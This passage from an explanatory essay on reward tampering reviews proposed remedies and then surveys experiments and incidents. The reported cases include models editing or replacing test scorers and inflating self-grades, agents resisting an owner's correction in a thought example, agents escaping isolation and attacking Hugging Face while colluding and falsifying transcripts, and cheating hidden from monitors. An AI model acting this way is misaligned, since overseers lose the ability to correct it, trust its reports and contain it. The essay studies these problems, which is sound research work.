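The remedy that Everitt and colleagues develop most fully goes back to a 2007 proposal by Schmidhuber for machines that can rewrite their own code. The agent still predicts what each plan would lead to, but it scores the predicted future with the reward function it has now, whatever function would be in place by then. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at step $t$, an ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises the first of these sums and the altered agent maximises the second:

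$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose the assistant's reward program gives 1 for each day on which a journey goes well, and ten days remain. If the assistant works honestly, it will succeed on eight of them. It could instead spend the first day rewriting the program to give 10 a day regardless of what happens, and then do nothing.

| Plan | Reward it would receive | Score by the present program |
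|---|---|---|
| Book journeys for ten days | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the program, then do nothing | 90 | 0 |

The ordinary agent compares 8 with 90 and tampers, while the altered agent compares 8 with 0 and books journeys. The altered agent predicts that the new program would give it more reward, but it doesn't value that reward. The same change also solves the problem of the fool, because an agent that scores a rock by what the expert has already told it gives the rock 0.

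The assistant may resist when its owner wants to change the program. Suppose the program now gives a reward of 1 for each flight booked, and after day five the owner will change it to reward train bookings instead. If the assistant spends one day blocking the change, it can then book nine flights. If it allows the change, it will book five flights and five trains. The present program gives no reward for trains, so an agent that predicts its own later behaviour compares 9 with 5 and blocks the change.

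Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the agent, which plans as if its current reward function will keep guiding its choices. It wrongly expects to book ten flights if it leaves the owner alone, compares 10 with 9, and doesn't interfere. They illustrate the difference with a grid world in which a program mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects the program to reward diamonds. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the program rewards. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The version that predicts its own change of behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the version that ignores the change walks past the user and gathers diamonds as intended.

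Ignoring future changes causes other problems. The second version might buy a non-refundable pass for ten flights just before the owner switches to trains. It also has no reason to protect the program from a hacker or an accident. And even an agent with no motive to damage its reward function may do so unintentionally, for example while deleting files to free space. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects for later work.

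They also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If other people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it intended to cooperate.

This design repairs the link between the code and the stored number but does nothing for earlier links. For example, the present program of the assistant with a reward button gives a reward of 1 whenever the button's circuit closes, so a future in which a robot arm holds the button down would get a perfect score. The design therefore needs a reward function that already refers to the right thing, and Everitt and colleagues say that specifying one remains an open problem. They also consider only outer alignment, so they don't explain how training would give an agent this way of planning. Programmers could write it directly into a planner, but not into a network trained with GRPO.

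### Rewarding what the agent believes

Calculating reward from the agent's whole history would, in theory, also stop it from falsifying the inputs. If some fixed policy does the task reliably, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But anyone able to write that function could program the policy directly, without training an agent.

A more practical idea comes from Hibbard, who had earlier proposed rewarding machines for human smiles. In 2012 he suggested calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the image would include the pictures, but one that uses the robot's own record of where the diamonds are would not.

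For this to work, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Inside a network, a belief is a list of numbers, and further training can change what the numbers stand for. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably booked" before an update and "probably not booked" after it. The beliefs must also include what matters. Training a model to predict observations gives it an incentive to represent only things that some future observation could reveal. If the owner hides their disappointment and it never affects anything the assistant can observe, the model may not represent it at all. This design can repair the link between the world and the sensor, but somebody still has to specify which beliefs should be rewarded.

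### Reward as evidence, with a constraint

An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal, instead of as the goal, gains nothing directly from forging reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that this change alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, and adds a constraint that does.

Their agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, including through tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, which determines $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that $s$ deserves $r$. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to "the owner wants their affairs in order" and 0.1 to "the owner wants the signal to read 1". It considers jamming the signal at 1 and doing no work.

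The agent is sure that if it tampered with its reward signal and then sat idle, it would receive a reward of 1. An unconstrained agent would treat that reward as evidence of what its owner wants. If the owner wanted their affairs in order, the idle state would deserve 0, so a reward of 1 would prove to the agent that the owner had wanted the signal all along. The agent therefore values the idle state at 1 and prefers tampering to honest work, which it values at 0.8. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unconstrained agent always values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

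The constraint is that the agent may consider only actions for which

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

in every state $s$ that might result. For the jammed signal, the chance of receiving a 1 is 100%, but the chance that the state deserves a 1 is only 10%. The two disagree, so the agent may not jam the signal. A successful journey passes, because the assistant expects a 1 and both hypotheses agree that the state deserves it. The idea behind this is that a decision to look for evidence shouldn't change what one expects to conclude. Opening the fridge may reveal milk, but deciding to open it is no evidence of milk, and holding up a photograph of milk is cheating. Under the constraint, the value of an action becomes

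$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes the received reward, so the agent doesn't gain by producing rewards, though it can still learn from genuine ones. The proposal's most attractive feature is that designers don't have to list the ways the agent might tamper.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the owner observes the true state and rates it correctly, and that the rating reaches the agent intact unless the agent deliberately interferes. It therefore addresses tampering between the owner's judgement and the stored number, but not flattery of the owner. The designers must also supply a starting distribution $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ wherever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly is an open question. Exact agreement would be hard to achieve in a real system, so the designers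 would have to allow some tolerance, and an optimiser would then search for tampering that fell just within it.

### Learning what a person wants

Assistance games go further and treat everything a person does as evidence of what that person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the AI are both rewarded for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The AI has to learn them from the person's requests, choices and corrections, and it treats a button press as further evidence.

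The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer. Suppose the assistant finds a flight and thinks it has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and the owner refuses whenever the flight would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. For the same reason, the assistant would let the owner switch it off, because the owner's wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do harm.

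The main objection is that the assistant defers only while it is uncertain. After a few years it may be 99% sure of its choice. Booking without asking is then worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. If the fare rises by 0.3 while the owner is in a meeting, booking without asking becomes the better choice. The same is true if the owner wrongly refuses one good flight in 20, which lowers the value of asking to about 9.4. The assistant might see an attempt to switch it off as another such mistake.

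Defenders can reply that an assistant which has truly learned what its owner wants should sometimes overrule them, and that nobody would complain about a flight they turn out to be glad of. But the assistant can be sure without being right. Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI never observes the person's real preferences, so it can't learn from its data how those preferences produce behaviour. The designers must supply that rule. Suppose the rule treats silence as twice as likely from a satisfied owner as from a dissatisfied one. Ten silent days then multiply the odds of satisfaction by 1,024. If this owner in fact never complains about anything, the assistant has learned nothing from the silence, yet it becomes almost certain that the owner is satisfied, and more certain with each further silent day.

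Combining the two approaches can soften the problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn preferences but plan as if nobody will change its method of learning. It then has no reason to resist if its owner replaces a method that is going wrong. Another of their designs uses the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. Manipulating the real user would not change that reward function. But the agent may then ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined case.

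Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy. Their argument about messages and what those messages refer to applies here too, because the AI observes a person's behaviour through a video feed or a log of keystrokes. Everitt and Hutter warn that simple versions of such an agent may alter their own inputs so that the evidence points to preferences that are easier to satisfy. An assistance game avoids this if the designers' rule correctly identifies which evidence the AI has spoiled. In principle, the design repairs the whole channel from the owner's wishes to the stored number. However, it replaces a description of human values with a description of how those values show in behaviour, and it isn't clear that this new description is much shorter.

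### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that that description can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They treat a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. Observers see only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and many different pairs produce the same policy.

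Suppose the assistant's owner keeps leaving home late and missing flights.

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| To catch the flight | Sensibly, but underestimates the traffic | $(p, R)$ |
| To miss the flight | Aims at the opposite of what they want, and underestimates the traffic | $(-p, -R)$ |
| Nothing | Would act this way whatever they wanted | $(p_\pi, 0)$ |
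| Exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly | $(p_g, R_\pi)$ |
| The opposite of everything they do | Always picks the worst option | $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ |

All five explanations fit every flight the owner has missed and will fit the next one too, so more observation doesn't help. The ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

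Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, makes matters worse here. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function generates the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a line or two to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. The second row is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

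Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each offer was a mistake, so it would have to capture the complexity of human error as well as that of human value. As with the thesis about value, the result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

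People often read one another's intentions quite well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't get from observation alone. An AI needs some of these assumptions too. Asking the owner doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and taking it as sincere is itself a normative assumption. A language model may well have learned many of these assumptions from text in which people explain each other's mistakes. If so, the proof is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2017, though somebody still has to decide that the AI should rely on those explanations and not on others.

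*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines a common assumption that can do real damage when it is wrong. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and assume that people choose the stretch with more reward in it. But people also consider what comes next. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. The paper proves that if people choose by long-run prospects and the comparisons cover single steps, then the learned "reward" is the value function plus a constant. An agent that maximises it may keep seeking situations that could lead to reward without ever obtaining that reward.

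In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from human therapists' transcripts. Good treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute, then gradually increases the time. The AI might keep asking for one minute, because each success earns it reward and a cured patient leaves. The paper's proof about an agent that never moves on to its final goal doesn't extend to realistic environments. There, the problem should arise mainly when the final goal is hard to revisit and the step before it is easy to repeat.

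### Pursuing the score less hard

Cohen and colleagues also consider imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and myopia as remedies. These mostly leave the score as it is and limit what the AI does to raise it.

An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, so it has no score to raise. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also doesn't apply to it, since it copies goals and mistakes together without having to separate them. Its safety depends on how the person behaves and how good the copy is. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that an imitator might be safe if the human takes only safe actions, but that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. The second claim seems too strong for small errors in everyday tasks, though not for a system that controls something dangerous. The greater drawback is that imitation gives up most of what reinforcement learning offers. On Hear This Idea, Cohen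 described reinforcement learning as the method for people who want a long-term goal achieved rather than just a copy of a human attempting it.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a method between imitation and maximisation. The AI generates plans that a person might plausibly make, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the human-like plans would tamper with the reward, the chance of picking one is at most $\varepsilon/q$. For example, if one plan in a million would tamper and the AI picks from the top 1%, the chance is at most one in 10,000. A maximiser would choose the tampering plan every time if it scored highest. The risk grows with repeated use, and over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of picking at least one tampering plan is about 63%. Quantilisation can tolerate a flawed score, but it needs a trustworthy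 source of human-like plans.

A risk-averse agent here means one that judges each plan by the worst result its hypotheses allow. In the earlier calculation, the assistant with 1,000 steps left tested the button because the test raised its expected reward. A risk-averse assistant compares only the worst cases, 799.2 for the test and 800 for honest work, and keeps working.

So pessimism removes the motive to experiment, as long as the agent hasn't ruled out the intended hypothesis. If a visitor accidentally leans on the button and a reward arrives, that hypothesis is ruled out, and even the worst case now favours holding the button down. A pessimistic agent will also avoid many things just because they are new, which limits its usefulness unless people show it what is safe. Cohen and Hutter developed the theory in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. When Cohen tried to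 get such an agent running, he told his interviewers that it was tricky and that "something's not working".

A myopic AI gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to seize the button to secure them. It also has no reason to prepare for later work, which makes a purely myopic assistant rather useless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the safety and recover the usefulness. The method trains the AI to optimise each step only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how well the step will serve the longer task. Suppose the assistant first writes the checklist used to judge its itineraries and then writes an itinerary. Ordinary training could teach it to write a lax checklist, because that would make the itinerary's reward easier to get. With MONA, the reward for the checklist depends only on the overseer's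 opinion of it.

This prevents schemes that need several steps, including ones the overseer would not have recognised. It doesn't stop the assistant from winning approval with a single flattering sentence, and its plans can be only as far-sighted as the overseer's approval. The training also may not make the AI itself myopic. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeking AI might care about distant incentives even if only local ones shaped it. The distant incentives will probably not conflict with the local ones, so training would not select against caring about them.

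## What experiments and incidents show

Most of these proofs are about theoretical agents. Applying the argument to real systems requires evidence that tampering can earn more reward than honest work, that trained systems tamper or cheat when it is easy, and that they do so because reward is their goal. There is now plenty of evidence for the first two claims. The third is much harder to establish, because a system with a habit of exploiting tests will usually act the same as one whose goal is a high score.

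### Learners that can set their own reward

In one early case, researchers used human judgments as the reward to train a simulated robot claw to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from MIRI, says that simple algorithms like this one found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024, cited in Metoyer, 2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving*) later found that language models trained in environments they could game may go on to tamper with their own reward.

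In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a direct form of tampering, in which a model sets its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news stories in one sentence. An outside measure scored each answer. In the control runs, this score was the reward. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the "self-grade" runs, the model's grade was the reward.

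When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. In the control runs, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 in the self-grade runs and by 0.55 in the honest runs, where they gained nothing from high grades. Control of the reward accounts for the difference of 0.37. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the outside measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words scores low. Grades rose much less for film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while it inflated its grades.

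A short proof by Africa and Ting explains why inflation wins. Suppose a top grade is always available and earns 1, while honest work earns at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1. Taking the top grade now is then better than working honestly now by at least

$$1 - r$$

however much or little the agent cares about later rewards. If honest summaries earn 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to tamper in a way that increases its reward, but not that either model wanted reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, so each high grade made further high grades more likely. A model that had only acquired a habit of writing "1" would produce the same figures. Africa and Ting also asked each model to write the number that became its reward, which is far easier than breaking into a grading program.

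### A capped reward can still go wrong

If an agent can gain only a limited amount by tampering, one might expect it to tamper a little and then get on with its work. Metoyer tested this with a reward modelled on hunger. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned it up to 1. It also had three needs, which grew over time and which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need was a number $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's total drive was

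$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

At each step, the agent received a reward equal to the fall in $D$. All three needs started at 0.5, so $D$ started at 0.75. The rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can never exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero.

Agents trained with PPO learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the extra action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another grid world, the extra action reduced successes from 20 out of 20 to none. Yet agents could earn more reward by finishing the task. An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75, while one that used the extra action once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

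The agents didn't become skilled tamperers either. Their choices stayed close to random, and when their needs grew slowly, the agents used the extra action less often than a random agent would. Easy relief seems mainly to have kept them from learning the task. Someone who knew exactly which behaviour earns the most reward would therefore still not have predicted what these agents did, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions based on ideal agents such as AIXI.

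Metoyer also charged the agents for each use of the extra action.

| Price per use | Runs that learned DoorKey | Share of steps spent on the extra action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer predicted that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1 and fail the task, but this modest penalty was enough to prevent that. However, the designer of a grid world knows which action is tampering and can penalise it, while the owner of the AI assistant would have to recognise every flattering report and forged confirmation first.

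### Frontier models on tests they can cheat

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has collected many examples of cheating by much more capable models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, switched off a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time, and returned the answer. On a set of programming problems, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success. Better test questions would not have helped there, because the real scorer never ran.

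o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually cheated in every run. One likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

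After o3 proposed its cheat for the graphics processor, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
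|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by only five runs, so it isn't clear that any of these instructions had an effect. The table does support Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and pursuing it. METR knew of only one case in which a human tester had cheated in a similar way, although the testers earned more money for higher scores. They did occasionally cheat in other ways, such as starting the clock late.

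METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training and carried the behaviour over to tests that resemble its training environments. This could mean that o3 pursues high scores wherever there are signs that its output is being scored, or that it learned a set of tricks that it uses on problems similar to those in training.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted every detected cheat as a failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheats as successes, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the runs with cheating.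 METR considered none of these measurements robust. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests.

Other studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes a report by Cursor, which makes programming software, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. Both found that more capable models generally cheat more, with exceptions for OpenAI's models in Cursor's report and Anthropic's Claude models on ImpossibleBench. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less cheating in more capable models. Models also cheat outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined real programming sessions and found models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated nearly 2% of the sessions as flagrant or highly consequential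 cases.

### What a model learns from successful cheating

A model rewarded for cheating in training may also start to misbehave in other ways. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model that learned to reward hack in the kind of environments Anthropic uses to train its products. Rogero reports that other misbehaviour increased drastically as a result, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

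The researchers reduced this effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheats and earns reward for it, but it is now following its instructions. Rogero says that researchers poorly understand why this works and that later work has found gaps in the protection. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating learns to defy its developers more generally, while a model with permission to cheat learns only to follow instructions.

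Whatever the mechanism, the result bears on Turner's dispute with people who expect agents to adopt their reward function as a goal. Training rewards the same kind of behaviour whether or not the instructions permit it, yet the resulting models behave differently in other situations. The reward function alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. This is encouraging for developers, because they can choose the instructions as well as the reward.

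### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents each tried to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

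Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

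The trouble began with tasks that an agent can't complete in the intended way, which the benchmark's designers estimate make up 30 to 40% of the total. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But they had also read the research paper about the benchmark, and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code improperly. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

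The agents broke into another company's systems to find out how to fool a grader that they thought read transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they had calculated.

Cohen's argument assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from. These agents formed hypotheses about their score, ran experiments to learn more about it, and put much more effort into the grading than into the work. The incident is strong evidence that current systems can do this. It also shows that an agent can be wrong about what controls its score and do serious damage before finding out. Cohen's agent eventually learns the truth from its rewards, but these agents received no reward during the attack that could correct their theory.

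Some agents also interfered with the record they expected to be graded on. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials of the technique. In the reasoning they examined, the agents always wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, never a human reader. This was attempted reward tampering in the strict sense, except that the grader the agents expected wasn't there.

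The agents' motives are less clear. Some agents took risks with their own tasks so that the others could learn about the scorer, which is odd behaviour for an AI pursuing only its own reward. But many of these volunteers had little to lose, since they had already seen the secret code and expected disqualification, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in certain cases included collaboration with other agents, so some of the cooperation may have been a learned habit. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

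The investigators list several limits. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They also chose most of the transcripts because the agents in them had used the message board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but this is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that never found it.

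### Testing whether models follow the grader

Cheating on a test usually both raises a model's score and completes the task as the test defines it, so it reveals little about which of the two the model was after. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what other people want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news stories and textbooks. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents didn't show any AI acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

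The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Researchers tested versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using that tool.

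| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Percentages can't move far when they start near 0 or 100, so for most of their comparisons Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

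where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two conditions. On this scale the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy that thought the grader wanted completion. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make it mostly honest. A similar pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

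The researchers also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether a programmer puts text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late versions of o3 sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and even an invented European law more than the early version did. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the model's choices changed much less over training. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, but it is still the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model attend more to its grader in particular.

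Results from two other models are harder to explain by narrow habits alone. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's programming style followed the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. A habit of editing tests doesn't explain why a model would change how it writes a loop to match a grader's supposed preference.

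The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They suspect they had trained that model too weakly. Whether or not they are right, the changes between versions of the same model are more reliable than the exact strength of any one preference. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents could have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

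The experiment also doesn't show what kind of motive it has found. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both an AI that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval as a means to something else. Turner's reward optimiser would give up finishing the task to get reward, but the late version of o3 never faced that choice, because pleasing the grader in the promise test meant finishing the task.

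Studies of newer models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on several Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the network's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. However, a model can use what it knows about a grader without caring about the grader's approval for its own sake.

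### Habits, instructions and the steps nobody has tested

These findings concern a small part of what models do. On the broad HCAST tasks, METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of o3's runs, though it may have missed some. High rates of cheating come mostly from tasks that are hard or impossible, or where the model can access the scoring program. Rogero cites one early set of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time. Neither figure measures a model's general level of honesty.

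Learned habits can look purposeful. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's explanation, as Rogero summarises it, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and later models learned from those answers. This explanation does not require that ChatGPT mentioned goblins in order to obtain reward. Much of the cheating on programming tests could also be learned habit. Some of it may also reflect a misunderstanding of the task, since METR allows that models may treat its tests as games in which finding an unexpected solution is part of the challenge.

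Habit is a weaker explanation for the changes in o3's honesty and for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which adapted their plans to a detailed theory of the scorer. But those systems tried to succeed at their current task or helped others succeed. No experiment has shown an AI that would take lasting control of its reward to protect it from people, which the argument about the button requires. The agents at OpenAI tried to get a passing mark, and there is no sign that they were trying to keep receiving marks indefinitely. Their behavior fits an AI that cares about reward only within its current task at least as well as it fits the patient assistant that gains from a takeover.

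No one has tested the argument on the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind. Language models are first trained on human text, so their behaviour is weak evidence for or against his prediction that such an AI would want its button pressed. The experiments also provide little evidence about Barnett's proposal in its strongest form, because most of the scorers that models have exploited were flawed programs, and better ones would have prevented many of the cheats. The exceptions are the cases where a model replaced the scorer or wrote its own grade, which better scoring would not have prevented.

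Future evidence may be harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It credited OpenAI with not training the model to hide its reasoning and with closely monitoring how it was used internally. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. If the next models cheat much less, METR would want to know whether they had stopped or had learned to avoid detection. It warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating somewhat discourages cheating but also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see.
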